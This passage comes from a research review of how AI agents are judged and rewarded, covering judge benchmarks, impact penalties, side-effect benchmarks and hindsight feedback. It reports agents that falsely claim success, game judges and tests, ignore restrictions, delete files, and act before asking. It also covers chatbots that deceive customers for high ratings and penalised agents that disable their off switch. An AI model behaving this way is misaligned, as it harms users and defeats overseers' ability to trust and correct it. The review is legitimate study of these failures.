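The judges' averages are close together, but scores on individual groups of tasks vary widely. GPT-5 was the best judge of safety refusals but did no better than chance on hard planning over several turns. That planning group has only 73 pairs, so the margin of error is about 11 points. GPT-5 also wrote the small edits that produced many of the near misses, and language models tend to favour their own text. This may have lowered its score, although Gemini 3 Flash did almost as badly on the same group. Developers who chose a judge by its average could miss such a weakness. All of these models are now well behind the best available.

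Wang and colleagues also report that accuracy was fairly stable below 4,000 tokens and fell sharply above 32,000, where several judges did worse than chance. The longest single trajectory has 29,622 tokens, so these lengths must combine both trajectories in a pair. Only three of the seven groups contain trajectories long enough for a pair to exceed 32,000 tokens: hard planning over one turn, hard planning over several turns, and error recovery. Pairs in these groups average only 9,000 to 13,000 tokens, which allows at most about 170 pairs above 32,000 even if all the others were almost empty. The real number is probably far lower.

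The top bin also contains no safety refusals, no tool-irrelevance pairs and no easy planning, so its pairs may be harder for reasons other than length. When length is measured in turns instead of tokens, the accuracy of general and generative judges rose from 60% on trajectories with five or fewer turns to 66% on those with more than 30, while that of scalar models fell from 57% to 52%. The benchmark is therefore weak evidence that length alone causes judges to fail.

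### What flawed judges would teach

A judge that is right 70% of the time can still be useful. In another of Wang and colleagues' tests, an agent made four attempts at each task and Qwen-Plus, acting as the judge, chose one. Its choices gave an overall score of 55.1, compared with 49.3 for choosing at random and 61.5 for always choosing the best attempt, so it captured about half of the possible gain. Using a judge to train the agent is riskier, because the agent can learn to exploit the judge's consistent errors.

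Wang and colleagues describe several such errors. When a user changes a request partway through, weak judges often reward the agent for finishing the original plan. Suppose the hospital network says halfway through that one coastal clinic must stay open. One agent delivers a polished plan that still closes the clinic, while another revises the plan to keep it open but leaves a few details unresolved. A judge with this flaw would pick the polished plan, and an agent trained on its choices would learn to finish the original plan despite corrections.

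Judges also tend to reward needless tool calls, apparently because using more tools looks more helpful. In one pair, the user asks for the sum of 5, 10 and 15, uses it in an equation, and then asks what would happen if the total were 50. One agent goes straight to the new equation. The other first adds 5, 10 and 15 again, and the label correctly marks it as worse. Training with a judge that preferred the second agent would teach agents to make needless tool calls.

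In one training run described in *Making Every Tool Call Count* (2026), the reward depended on whether a tool call fitted the goal but not on what information it returned. The model's image searches climbed towards four per task, compared with about 0.5 in runs where the reward also depended on the information, and its reward for correct answers collapsed. *BabelJudge* (2026) proposes checking a judge for bias towards longer trajectories before training, by adding redundant steps to a good trajectory and counting how often the judge prefers the longer version.

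Another error is to reward any retry, even one that can't work. In the rejected trajectory of one pair, an agent asks a drawing program for an image and gets back a heading with no image data. It repeats the same call twice instead of trying the program's other export method. In the preferred trajectory, an agent reads an error message about a colour, adds the missing value and succeeds. A judge that couldn't tell these apart would teach agents to repeat failed actions without finding out what went wrong.

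Even the label is questionable in this example. In the abridged log that Wang and colleagues print, the preferred agent's first image request also returned only a heading, and the agent later presented the image without comment, while the other agent admitted that something was missing.

Judges also often let a long run of good steps outweigh a violation at the end. In one conversation about a hospital's computer systems, the user first gets help with several legitimate problems, then asks for a script to switch off a badge check on some kiosks for half an hour, without formal approval. One agent refuses and suggests requesting an emergency exception, while the other writes the script. The rubric scores a trajectory by its worst safety failure, so the agent that wrote the script gets the lowest score. If judges let the earlier help outweigh the violation instead, agents trained on their judgments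 would learn that enough useful work can make up for one.

Agents can also mislead a judge by how they describe their own work. *AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 judges against six experts' labels for 1,302 trajectories of agents using websites. No judge had a precision above 70%, so at least 30% of the trajectories that each judge called successful had failed. In one such failure, the user asked for the item in the second row and second column. The agent opened an item from the first row but wrote that it was the right one, and the judge accepted this claim. Training on such verdicts would reward agents for claiming success, much as hiding errors was rewarded in Lang and colleagues' example of the software log.

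### Long inputs

Judges can fail because the text is long, because the plan is complex, or because the consequences that matter come later. These problems need different remedies, so it helps to know which ones a benchmark tests.

Tang, Ji and colleagues (2025) studied length most directly in *LongRM*. In their benchmark, Long-RewardBench, a judge reads a document of up to 128,000 tokens and chooses between answers to a question about it. In their first tests, with two kinds of task, the accuracy of all four judges fell below the 50% that guessing would give once the document reached about 4,000 tokens. One judge scored 0% at the greatest length on one of the tasks. With long inputs, the judges often failed to follow the required answer format or wrote an explanation that contradicted their choice.

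Tang and colleagues improved smaller judges through training. They had a strong model judge answers using only the relevant passages, then put the rest of the document back and trained the smaller judges on the full text. One judge with 8 billion parameters slightly outperformed Gemini 2.5 Pro on the benchmark.

Later models have largely overcome the problem at these lengths. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) reran a sample of the benchmark in November 2026, and GPT-5.6 stayed at about 81% accuracy from 4,000 to 64,000 tokens. Kev-4B, a small model, started at 78% and fell by about 20 points at 8,000 tokens. The sample had only 17 items at the greatest length, but GPT-5.6's steady results at shorter lengths make it unlikely that its score there was due to chance.

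### Complex plans

Stronger models have made less difference when the request itself is unclear. In *AgentJudgeBench*, Verma, Saha and colleagues (2026) made requests vaguer without changing the correct sequence of tool calls. Six judges then scored agents' sequences of calls on tool choice, inputs, order and how fully they covered the request. The researchers measured how closely each judge's scores matched those of a program given the correct sequence.

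On the vaguest requests, all six judges, regardless of size, scored between 77% and 82% when they couldn't see the correct sequence. Reasoning step by step added at most 0.3 points. A detailed rubric added as much as 6.5 points for one combination of judge and agent, but the gain didn't hold for every combination. One plausible explanation is that the vague requests left out information about what the user wanted, which a larger model can't recover by reasoning more.

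AgentHorizon tests whether judges notice small departures from clear instructions. People recorded themselves carrying out two closely related tasks, and the researchers swapped the instructions so each recording showed competent work on the wrong request. GPT-5.5 was right 93% of the time on the easier tasks and 81% on those that three open models had found difficult. In the harder set, it rejected 90% of the mismatched recordings but also 28% of the correct ones. An agent trained on its verdicts would go unrewarded for more than a quarter of its successes on such tasks.

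Some of the mismatched recordings complete the task but also do something harmful or risky that nobody asked for, such as posting an update to a channel that all staff can read. GPT-5.5 both rejected these and identified the problem as a side effect only 24% of the time, and no other judge exceeded 12%. Its rejection rate across all mismatched recordings suggests that it usually rejected these too, but for a different reason. That may be good enough for a reward that only records success or failure, but it is much less useful to developers who want to know what harm their agent does.

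In AgentRewardBench, Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues looked most closely at the side-effect warnings of GPT-4o mini, a judge that, by contrast, warned too often. In its standard setup, it flagged 71% of the trajectories that had side effects, but only about one in 14 of its warnings was correct.

### Consequences outside the record

None of these benchmarks tests whether a judge can foresee distant consequences. The reason lies in how their creators decide which verdict is correct:

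| Benchmark | What the judge reads | What decides the correct verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Long-RewardBench | A long document and short answers | Automatic scores for the answers |
| ToolRM's benchmark | A conversation and two possible next steps | Tests of the tool calls and their results |
| Plan-RewardBench | Two trajectories | A panel of models that reads them |
| AgentRewardBench | One trajectory on a website | Experts who read it |
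| AgentJudgeBench | A sequence of tool calls | A program that knows the correct sequence |
| AgentHorizon | Screenshots and actions | Reviewers who compare them with the instruction |

In every case, the correct verdict is available as soon as the agent finishes. The side effects in AgentHorizon come closest to the consequences of a plan, but they are immediate and the screenshots show the action that caused them. Plan-RewardBench's rubrics limit the panel to behaviour the user can see. A judge could therefore get a perfect score on all six benchmarks and still overlook the laundry when comparing the hospital plans.

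A judge that gathers its own evidence might do better. It could check the laundry's accounts to see how much of its income comes from the hospital, and factor in the likely closure. This would help with facts already on record, but the judge would still have to forecast how patients respond to later blood results or shorter clinic hours.

Much of the good performance also depends on seeing the outcome. *Actor, Judge, or Teacher?* (2026) found that when models saw the complete trajectory, they could recognise which actions had helped an agent reach its goal, including actions they overlooked when acting themselves. A judge working during a run sees only the steps taken so far, and a judge reading a three-year plan sees none. Even in Planorama, where the results arrived within minutes, reward models predicted them little better than chance.

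## Measuring and limiting side effects

We can't expect raters or judges to notice everything a hospital plan does to a laundry in the next town. But they may not need to if the agent has a general reason to leave things as they are. Researchers have tried to give agents such a reason by penalising side effects, which are changes the task didn't call for. They use a formula called an impact measure to score how much the agent has changed the world, then subtract that score from its reward.

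Impact regularization assumes that people have already arranged much of the world to suit themselves, as Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans explain in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (2021). If so, a large change that nobody asked for is more likely to hurt than to help.

### A penalty for changing the world

Most proposals share a form that Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, set out:

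total reward = task reward − λ × d(current state, baseline state)

The baseline is a reference state of the world, such as how things would be if the agent had done nothing. The deviation d measures how far the world is from that baseline, and the developers choose the weight λ.

Suppose a robot could save a second by walking through a vase. The penalty for breaking the vase outweighs the second saved, so the robot walks around it. A robot that makes omelettes has to break eggs, but the reward for the omelette outweighs the penalty. A flat ban on irreversible changes would protect the vase but would also prevent the robot from making the omelette.

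One simple choice for d is how hard it would be to get back to the baseline. The trouble is that this score reaches its maximum as soon as the agent does anything irreversible, so breaking a hundred vases costs no more than breaking one. Krakovna and colleagues therefore proposed relative reachability, which looks at all the states the agent could still bring about:

d = (1/N) × Σ max(R(baseline, s) − R(current, s), 0)

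The sum runs over all N possible states s. R(x, s) measures how easily the agent can get from state x to state s. In the simplest version, R(x, s) is 1 if the agent can certainly get there and 0 if it can't.

Take a room with one vase and five places for the robot to stand. The vase is either intact or broken, so there are ten possible states. While the vase is intact, the robot can reach all ten. Once it breaks, the five states with an intact vase are gone for good. R falls from 1 to 0 for those five and doesn't change for the others, so

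d = (5 × 1 + 5 × 0) / 10 = 0.5

With λ at 1, the robot will take any detour that lowers its reward by less than 0.5. If the room has two vases, there are twenty states. Breaking one vase still scores 0.5, while breaking both scores 0.75, so the measure increases with the amount of damage.

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, generalised the idea from states to goals. Their method, attainable utility preservation, gives the agent a set of auxiliary goals besides its real task. It doesn't pursue these goals, but it pays a penalty for changing how well it could pursue them:

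penalty(s, a) = Σ |Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, nothing)|

total reward = task reward − λ × penalty(s, a) / scale(s)

Q_i(s, a) is the most the agent could achieve on auxiliary goal i if it took action a now and then pursued that goal as well as it could. Q_i(s, nothing) is the same quantity if the agent does nothing at this step. The scale is usually the sum of Q_i(s, nothing) over all the auxiliary goals, so the penalty is a fraction of the total the agent could have achieved on those goals if it had done nothing at this step.

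The auxiliary goals can even be random. Suppose that each one gives every state in the one-vase room a random value between 0 and 1, and that the robot can walk to the best state and stay there. The best of ten random values averages 0.91, and the best of five averages 0.83. Breaking the vase therefore reduces what the robot can achieve by about 8%, although none of the goals is about vases.

Turner and colleagues argue that this protects goals the designers forgot. Spilling paint in a factory interferes with every goal that involves a clean floor, probably including the one the designers should have written down.

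Their penalty counts gains in ability as well as losses. If it counted only losses, an agent could disable its own off switch without penalty, because staying switched on makes almost every goal easier to achieve.

### Choosing a baseline

The most obvious baseline, the state of the world when the agent started, gives the agent an incentive to prevent changes that have other causes. In one of Krakovna and colleagues' test environments, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi towards a hungry customer. Eating the sushi is irreversible, so the agent takes the dish off the belt.

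Comparing with a world in which the agent never acted solves this, since the customer would have eaten the sushi anyway, but it creates another problem, called offsetting. Suppose a vase is about to fall off the end of a belt and the agent earns a reward for rescuing it. Without the agent the vase would have broken, so an intact vase counts as a deviation from the baseline. After collecting its reward, the agent puts the vase back on the belt to break, which removes the deviation.

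Turner and colleagues introduced the stepwise inaction baseline, which compares each action with doing nothing at that one step. The agent is penalized once for rescuing the vase, at the step when it earns the reward, and gains nothing by breaking it later. But this baseline can miss delayed effects. When an agent puts a vase on a conveyor belt, nothing breaks at that step, and by the time the vase falls, the baseline already includes the fall. To catch such effects, the agent has to predict what would happen next with and without its action, and compare the two.

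| Baseline | The current world is compared with | Bad incentive |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | The world when the agent started | Stop other people from changing things |
| Inaction | The world if the agent had never acted | Undo its own good work |
| Stepwise inaction | The world if the agent had skipped its last action | Cause harm that appears later, unless it has to look ahead |

Turner and colleagues tested these choices in five small grid worlds, using 30 random auxiliary goals. Their full method, which looked nine steps ahead, behaved well in all five. The version with a starting-state baseline interfered with a moving pallet, the version with an inaction baseline put the vase back, and the version that counted only losses disabled its off switch. Relative reachability, which they tested with an inaction baseline and only losses counted, both put the vase back and disabled its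 off switch. They expect that it would have passed with their baseline and with gains counted too. So the choice of baseline and whether gains are counted seem to matter more than whether the formula counts states or goals.

### SafeLife

*SafeLife 1.0* (Wainwright and Eckersley, 2019) presents a harder test than a grid world with one vase, which has few side effects to find. It is based on Conway's Game of Life, in which patterns of live cells grow and die on a grid according to simple rules. The agent earns points for creating patterns in marked squares or removing red ones. The grid also contains green patterns that are worth no points, and many of them fall apart if disturbed. An agent passes the test if it leaves the green patterns alone without being told that they matter.

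To measure side effects, the researchers ran each level with and without the agent and compared where the green cells ended up. When the game contained random elements, they averaged over 1,000 moments from each run. They used this measure only for testing, because an agent trained on it would learn only to protect green cells.

They trained some agents on points alone and others with a simple penalty for every cell that differed from its starting state. Each result below is an average over 100 levels, as a share of the maximum possible.

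| Task | Penalty weight λ | Task completed | Damage to green patterns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Create patterns, still surroundings | 0 | 48% | 35% |
| | 1 | 42% | 21% |
| | 2 | 27% | 13% |
| Remove patterns, still surroundings | 0 | 76% | 27% |
| | 1 | 70% | 19% |
| | 2 | 53% | 10% |
| Remove patterns, random surroundings | 0 | 76% | 28% |
| | 0.5 | 70% | 23% |
| | 1.5 | 1% | 1% |

The penalty reduced damage in still surroundings, with a moderate loss of performance, but it worked badly in random ones, where a device called a spawner also keeps generating yellow patterns at random. With λ at 0.5, disruption of the yellow patterns rose from 9%, about the same as if the agent hadn't touched them, to 91%. The agent had an incentive to destroy new yellow cells because they made the grid differ from its starting state. With λ at 1.5, the agent did almost nothing.

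In a third task, the agent only had to find the exit. Even a weight of 0.1 cut its success rate from 64% to 7%, and damage to green patterns didn't fall.

Wainwright and Eckersley had expected this penalty to do badly in changing surroundings. They didn't test relative reachability or attainable utility preservation, which they thought needed more research before anyone could use them in environments this large. The SafeLife results are therefore evidence against the starting-state baseline, but not against impact measures in general. Lindner and colleagues report that later work scaled attainable utility preservation to more complex environments.

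### When doing nothing is not safe

Lindner and colleagues raised several objections that also apply to the better baselines. One is that doing nothing isn't always safe. If an agent is driving a car on a motorway, the baseline in which it stops acting leads to a crash. The same problem can develop more slowly in the hospital network. If the network is running out of money, a plan that changes nothing might end with a hospital closing.

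Sometimes an agent should also undo what it did. In an example that Lindner and colleagues take from Krakovna, an agent opens the front door to go shopping, and the wind will knock over a vase unless the agent closes the door. With a stepwise baseline that looks ahead, the agent is penalized for the broken vase when it opens the door. Closing the door saves the vase but doesn't remove the penalty. The agent should undo changes that were only a means to the task, like the open door, but not the task's results, like the rescued vase. Neither inaction baseline makes this distinction.

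Choosing λ is difficult as well. The usual advice is to start with λ so high that the agent does nothing, then lower it until the agent becomes useful. However, the range of values that are both safe and useful may be very narrow, so developers could skip past it in a single step, and they might not notice if the harms appear slowly.

### Plans meant to change a great deal

The vase robot has a small task and should leave almost everything else in the room as it is. Reorganising a hospital network is different because the managers are asking for a large change.

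Lindner and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with an agent that runs a chemical plant. Its reward rises with production and falls with the mass of waste it releases. One reaction produces a little waste that is mostly toxic, and another produces more waste that is harmless, such as oxygen. The agent picks the toxic one. Changing λ, the weight on the waste penalty, doesn't help, because the agent shuts the plant down if the weight is high and still releases the toxic waste if it is low.

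The same thing can happen with the hospital plans. Plan A has a visible advantage of 3 over Plan B but causes thirty unseen harms of 0.15 each. Suppose an impact measure adds up the sizes of the thirty effects and gets 4.5. With λ at 1, Plan A scores 1.5 below Plan B, which is correct. Now suppose the thirty effects are benefits, such as shorter queues. Plan A is then better by 7.5, but the penalty is still 4.5, so the agent rejects it.

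A realistic measure would also count the changes the managers want. Moving all laboratory work to one site changes far more than losing the laundry does. A weight high enough to save the laundry could therefore rule out any reorganisation, and a weight low enough to allow one could be too low to protect the laundry.

Someone also has to decide which changes count. The review *Low-impact agency* (Naiff and Goel, 2023) gives the example of an AI that works out that its actions will shift the planets' orbits within a billion years. Measured by the mass displaced, killing everyone on Earth would be trivial in comparison. An impact measure therefore has to include some account of what people care about, although it was meant to make spelling that out unnecessary.

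Naiff and Goel review a proposal to track billions of features that matter to people, such as the air pressure in Dhaka or the closing price of the Shanghai stock exchange, and penalise deviations. The deviations have to be combined into one number, and the method matters a great deal when consequences are diffuse. One method they mention is to take the largest deviation, and under that rule thirty harms of 0.15 count the same as one.

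Relative reachability has a similar weakness. Each vase the robot breaks removes half the states it could still reach, so the first adds 0.5 to the score, the second 0.25 and the third 0.125. If the hospital plan's thirty harms were all permanent and independent of each other, the thirtieth would add about a billionth. An agent that had already caused the first few would have almost no reason to avoid the rest.

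A plain weighted sum avoids this only if the weights are right. Choosing them means deciding how many late blood results are as bad as one lost job, which is the judgement raters find hard.

Attainable utility preservation replaces these weights with a choice of auxiliary goals. But it measures what the agent itself could still achieve, which the closure of a laundry hardly affects. The penalty would reflect the closure only if someone had thought in advance to include a goal that depended on the laundry or on something closely connected with it.

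Harms that arrive late may escape the penalty too. Looking nine steps ahead is enough in a grid world. Krakovna and colleagues' version includes all future steps but gives later ones less weight. Turner and colleagues used a discount of 0.4% per step. If each step is a day, an effect that begins in three years gets only about 1% of the weight of one that begins today. (If each step is a month, it gets 87%, so an innocent-looking technical choice can decide whether the third year counts.)

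Finally, the penalty can count only the effects that the agent's model of the world predicts. If the model doesn't predict that the laundry will close, the agent isn't penalized for the closure. A penalty would still help wherever the agent knows more than the rater, since the rater would no longer have to notice the harm herself. But Naiff and Goel point out that the agent would have an incentive to adopt a model in which its actions seem to have little impact.

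### What defenders reply

Krakovna and colleagues describe bad incentives and call avoiding them "a bare minimum" for an agent that is both safe and useful. They never claimed to have a complete solution.

Turner and colleagues' best evidence is that five random goals were enough to discourage side effects. If goals had little to do with each other, it would have taken an enormous number to find any that did. This suggests that actions which damage many goals tend to damage the forgotten one too. I expect the argument to be strongest for disasters, which interfere with nearly everything, and weakest for a late blood result, which interferes with very little.

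Naiff and Goel add that people may agree about impact more easily than about value. Two political enemies would both call an invasion a major event, even if one wanted it. A measure of impact can also safely overestimate an action's impact, because doing so only makes the agent less useful. They also suggest training a model to recognise impact from human feedback, because the formal definitions of impact all have shortcomings. But everyone would agree that both hospital plans have a large impact, and the managers would still have to choose one.

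Lindner and colleagues suggest treating a high penalty as a sign that the agent should ask its designers for feedback, instead of automatically counting it against the action. This seems to be the most useful reply for such plans. An agent could list the largest changes it expects from each plan and ask the managers which ones they want. The measure wouldn't have to tell good changes from bad ones, but it would still have to predict them, and a long list of small changes would bring back the problem of adding them up.

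They also answer the objection that, because of chaos, almost any action eventually changes the weather, so comparing one exact future with another makes every action seem to have an enormous impact. Comparing the probabilities of different futures would mostly avoid this problem, because lifting a finger doesn't make a hurricane noticeably more likely. When they wrote, they knew of no impact measure that compared probabilities this way.

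### Penalties for language-model agents

The original formulas need every Q_i, the best achievable result for each auxiliary goal, and nobody can calculate these for an agent that sends emails or writes plans. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, replace them with scores from other models. Each overseer model scores a proposed action and a cautious alternative, and the penalty is the sum of the differences:

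penalty(a) = Σ |q_i(a) − q_i(cautious action)|

Their method also adjusts λ while the agent works:

new λ = old λ + η × (loss − α)

The loss is 1 if the last action did harm and 0 if it didn't, α is the rate of harm the developers will tolerate, and η sets the size of the adjustment. With α at 0.10 and η at 0.1, a harmful action raises the weight λ by 0.09 and a harmless one lowers it by 0.01. The weight therefore settles at a level where about one action in ten does harm. Overman and Bayati prove that the long-run rate won't exceed α if the cautious action is always harmless and the overseers can tell it apart from the others.

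They tested the method on text adventure games in which a player can win by lying, stealing or hurting people. Claude Sonnet 4.5 played, and five copies of the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 acted as overseers, each responsible for one ethical concern. In the game *Hero of Kendrickstone*:

| | Avoidable violations | Game reward |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 21.5% | 54.0 |
| Target of 15% | 12.7% | 55.5 |
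| Target of 10% | 10.9% | 49.0 |
| Target of 5% | 6.2% | 39.5 |
| Always the most cautious action | 0% | 35.0 |

The method removed about two-fifths of the violations without reducing reward, but removing more lowered reward substantially. Separate calls to Sonnet 4.5 identified the violations, so the table omits any that this model doesn't recognise.

This solves the problem of choosing λ, but only if somebody observes the harm. Overman and Bayati allow for delays, which raise the guaranteed limit on the rate of harm by up to D/t, where D is the longest delay, counted in decisions, and t is the number of decisions so far. If an agent writes one hospital plan a week and the harm takes three years to appear, D is 156, and it would take 1,560 plans, or thirty years, to bring that term down to 0.1.

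*The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) studied agents that do favours for other agents, sometimes at the expense of an absent team. In cases designed as traps, a penalty for harming the absent team reduced the share of favours that did so from 43.9% to 24.1%. One drawback was that agents granted fewer favours, 70.5% instead of 77.5%. Automatic reports of errors that a favour had caused elsewhere seemed to work differently, by letting agents keep helping in safer ways. These results are encouraging for people outside the conversation, but the researchers knew which team could be harmed and how to check for harm.

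Other researchers use ideas from impact measures to grade safeguards rather than to train agents. *Ajar* (2026) tests defences meant to block actions an agent doesn't need. It weights each unnecessary action by whether anyone could undo it and how far its effects reach, so letting an agent transfer funds counts against a defence more than letting it read a calendar.

### Damage in offices and file systems

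Researchers studying current agents check for particular changes that the user didn't authorise or wouldn't want, and have largely set aside general formulas for measuring impact.

*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) introduces SABench, a set of 201 office tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. Each task comes with a list of the changes that the user's request permits. A program records every change the agent makes, and anything not on the list (apart from minor bookkeeping) counts as collateral damage:

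damage = changes made − changes permitted

For example, a user asks the agent to answer a customer's email about an outage. The agent answers it but also comments on a linked internal ticket without being asked. In other tasks the request is ambiguous, such as "Forward Alice's Q3 Plan email" when there are two. In those tasks, the agent may not change anything until it has asked which email the user means.

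Each of 11 models attempted every task once. Damage occurred in 15.2% of the 2,211 runs, and about half of it was visible outside the organisation. Models with similar success rates differed widely in how often they caused damage. For example, GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek V3.2 both achieved the goal about 88% of the time, but GPT-5.4 caused damage in 7.5% of runs and DeepSeek V3.2 in 23.9%.

The paper's headline figure is that 12.8% of successful runs caused damage. This overstates how often agents complete a task but also cause damage, because ambiguous tasks have no goal to meet and every run on them counts as successful. On the other 156 tasks, 4.1% of successful runs caused damage. Ambiguous tasks account for more than half of the damage. In 38.8% of runs on them, agents acted before asking, despite instructions to ask first.

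Telling agents to confirm before making changes reduced damage by 52–71% in three models, but the agents achieved the goal 13–17 percentage points less often. Like the penalties in SafeLife, the instruction made agents safer partly by making them do less.

*VERIHARM-BENCH* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2026) looked for more serious harm in tasks that require an agent to write a shell script, a short program that works directly on a computer's files. In one task, the user wants to append a source file to another file, without appending the same material twice if the script is run again. An agent met this requirement by emptying the source file, which the user never asked it to change. The script still passed the task's test because the merged file was correct.

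The researchers generated such cases automatically from 200 ordinary tasks. One model slightly reworded a task, leaving something vague or giving the agent more discretion, and wrote a test for one specific harm. Another model then attempted the reworded task. If it passed the original test and also caused the harm, the researchers kept the case as a candidate. Otherwise, the first model could try again up to four times. Model judges then helped pick the best 150 of the 1,046 candidates.

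Four stronger models that had played no part in this completed 95% of the tasks on average, but only 37% without causing the harm. The best of them, GPT-5.6-Sol, completed 45% without causing it.

The researchers selected tasks on which an agent had already done damage, so these figures don't show that coding agents usually damage something. They do show that stronger models often do harm on the same tasks. Some of the cases are also invalid. When people checked 25 of the 150, they rejected four, for instance because the request could reasonably include the supposed harm. If 16% of all the cases are invalid and the models triggered the harm in every invalid case, they would still have completed the task and done real harm in about 42% of runs.

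In *What Breaks When LLMs Code?*, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) looked for safety failures in ordinary use. They collected 16,586 complaints that users of AI coding tools had posted on GitHub, a website where developers share code and report problems. Language models narrowed these to 789, and people confirmed 547 as real safety failures. A failure could count without involving an attacker or a malicious request.

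They rated 326 of the failures, or 60%, as high or critical in severity. Data loss occurred in 170 and a security breach in 101. The most common kind of failure was an agent ignoring an explicit restriction. Another 134 involved destructive actions such as deleting files, and in 86 the agent claimed to have done something it hadn't. One agent deleted 3,421 lines of working code.

Nobody knows how many sessions went well, so these counts don't give a failure rate. They also include only what users noticed, blamed on the agent and thought worth reporting, so they overrepresent sudden, obvious damage.

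One report describes a kind of harm that such a collection can miss. A developer asked an agent to set up cloud storage for a small test dataset, and the agent chose a database that cost $375 a month. Everything seemed to work, but six months later the developer received a bill for about $2,400. The setup should have cost around $30. Al Hasan and Biswas found only two cases of this kind of waste. It may be rare, or most people may pay the bill without reporting it.

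### Why files are easier than hospitals

The tests for damaged files work because a computer can hold a complete record of everything the agent could have changed. Chen and colleagues run each task in a sealed environment and inspect it afterwards. There is no comparable record of a hospital network, its suppliers and the surrounding towns.

The baseline is also easier to establish in the sealed environment. Nothing else happens there, so if a file is empty at the end, the agent emptied it. Outside it, a laundry might lose its largest customer, face rising energy prices and then close, and people could argue for years about which was to blame.

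Even under these conditions, people don't always agree about what counts as harm. Three people judged whether Chen and colleagues' cases were valid, and they agreed only moderately (kappa = 0.54). The test also checks for only one specific harm per task, so an agent could pass it while doing other damage. Testing the hospital plans this way would require knowing all thirty harms in advance and writing a separate test for each.

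SABench's definition of damage has a different problem. It protects users from an agent that exceeds its instructions, but when the hospital's managers approve Plan A, they authorise the agent to cancel the laundry's contract. The cancellation is then on the list of permitted changes, so the damage score is zero.

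## Asking for feedback after the consequences are known or simulated

The hospital's managers might not have approved Plan A if they had known that the laundry would close. Like Planorama's users, they had to give foresight feedback, which is a judgement made before anyone carries out the plan and so depends on a forecast. Hindsight feedback is a judgement made after seeing the consequences or a simulation of them.

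Waiting for real consequences is slow, and some of them hurt people. *RLHS* (final version July 2026) therefore simulates them, using a method called reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation.

### Buying a television

In the main experiment, an online shop sells three televisions, and a chatbot advises a customer who needs a particular feature, such as 8K resolution. The chatbot can see a table of every set's features, but the customer can't. A language model plays the customer, and training goes through four steps:

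1. The chatbot answers the customer's questions.
2. The customer buys one of the sets or leaves without one.
3. A world model, which is a model that predicts what happens next, supplies the outcome. For example, the new television turns out not to have 8K resolution.
4. The customer, who has been through all this in two shops, says which one gave better service.

Ordinary preference feedback leaves out the third step. The rest of the training is the same.

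The researchers give each purchase a score, which they call true utility. If the set has the required feature, the score is the price of the cheapest suitable set divided by the price the customer paid. A customer who pays $500 when the cheapest suitable set costs $400 scores 400/500, or 0.8. A set without the feature scores −1, and buying nothing scores 0.

Two further definitions describe what a rater responds to:

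foresight value = Σ (probability the customer gives a state of the world after the conversation) × (utility in that state)

hindsight value = Σ (probability the world model gives that state) × (utility in that state)

The formulas differ only in whose probabilities they use. The chatbot can change the customer's probabilities by talking to her.

Suppose no television on sale has 8K resolution. One shop's chatbot claims that a certain set is the cheapest one with 8K. The customer is 95% sure this is true, so she expects a utility of 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × (−1) = 0.9. The other shop's chatbot admits that none of its sets is suitable, so she leaves with a utility of 0. If she compares the shops before finding out that the first shop's set lacks 8K, the Bradley-Terry formula gives that shop a 71% chance of being preferred. If she compares them afterward, her utility from that shop is −1, and the chance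 drops to 27%.

The world model simulates the outcome using the product table and the purchase, but not the conversation. A more convincing lie about a television therefore can't improve the simulated outcome of buying it. It only makes the customer more likely to buy the wrong set, which now counts against the chatbot.

This argument doesn't require a perfect world model. If the world model is wrong about the screen 20% of the time, whatever the chatbot says, the lie earns 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × (−1) = −0.6 on average, which is still worse than the 0 for honesty.

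### Satisfied customers with the wrong television

The researchers also simulated restaurant recommendations and advice on online courses. In each setting, they used 10,000 comparisons to train two small models that are now old, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B. A larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the customer and served as the world model.

With immediate feedback, customers' satisfaction rose during training while their true utility fell. These are the final results for Llama-2-7B in the television shop and others like it, when the researchers trained it with a reward model:

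| Feedback during training | Satisfaction (−1 to 1) | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| Hindsight, large world model | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| Hindsight, Llama-2-7B as its own world model | 0.49 | 0.12 |

Only customers who buy an unsuitable product score below 0, so an average of −0.71 means that at least 71% of customers did so and would have been better off buying nothing. Hindsight feedback raised the average to 0.18, a large improvement but not much better than buying nothing. The small world model worked nearly as well as the large one, as expected from the argument about independent errors. In the restaurant and course settings, immediate feedback also raised satisfaction and lowered true utility, while hindsight feedback raised utility.

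The researchers then tested two versions of Llama-3-8B on 200 people, who each shopped for one product that had to meet a given requirement. Participants rated the chatbot, found out whether anything they had bought met the requirement, and rated the chatbot again. Buyers could then keep or return the product, and the researchers counted a return as regret.

| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on hindsight feedback |
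|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret | 64% | 23% |

The first ratings differed by 0.05, well within what chance would produce with 100 people in each group. A developer who collected only those ratings would have had no sign that one chatbot was misleading its customers. The ratings given after the outcome differed by more than a point.

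This is good evidence that hindsight helps when a single fact determines the better choice, but it covers only ten shopping scenarios, and nobody spent their own money. The evidence that a language model can stand in for human customers is weaker. In each of another ten scenarios, the model preferred the same shop as the majority of 30 people. Ten matches out of ten would not be very surprising even if the true rate of agreement were 75%, and comparing the model only with the majority ignores how much people disagreed.

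Although the researchers trained the chatbot only on shopping, hindsight training also made it somewhat more truthful on other tasks. On tests for invented facts, Llama-3-8B's average accuracy rose from 44% to 50% after hindsight training, compared with 43% after training on immediate feedback.

Even in hindsight, a buyer may not learn that she missed a better deal. In one failure, a customer needed a dishwasher with adjustable racks. Two models had them, at $950 and $770, but the hindsight-trained chatbot mentioned only the $950 one. The customer bought it and was satisfied because it did what she needed. Her utility was 770/950, or 0.81, and she never learned that she had overpaid. The researchers call this kind of feedback partial hindsight because the customer sees only the outcome of her own choice. They also tested oracle hindsight, in which she receives all the relevant information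 before judging.

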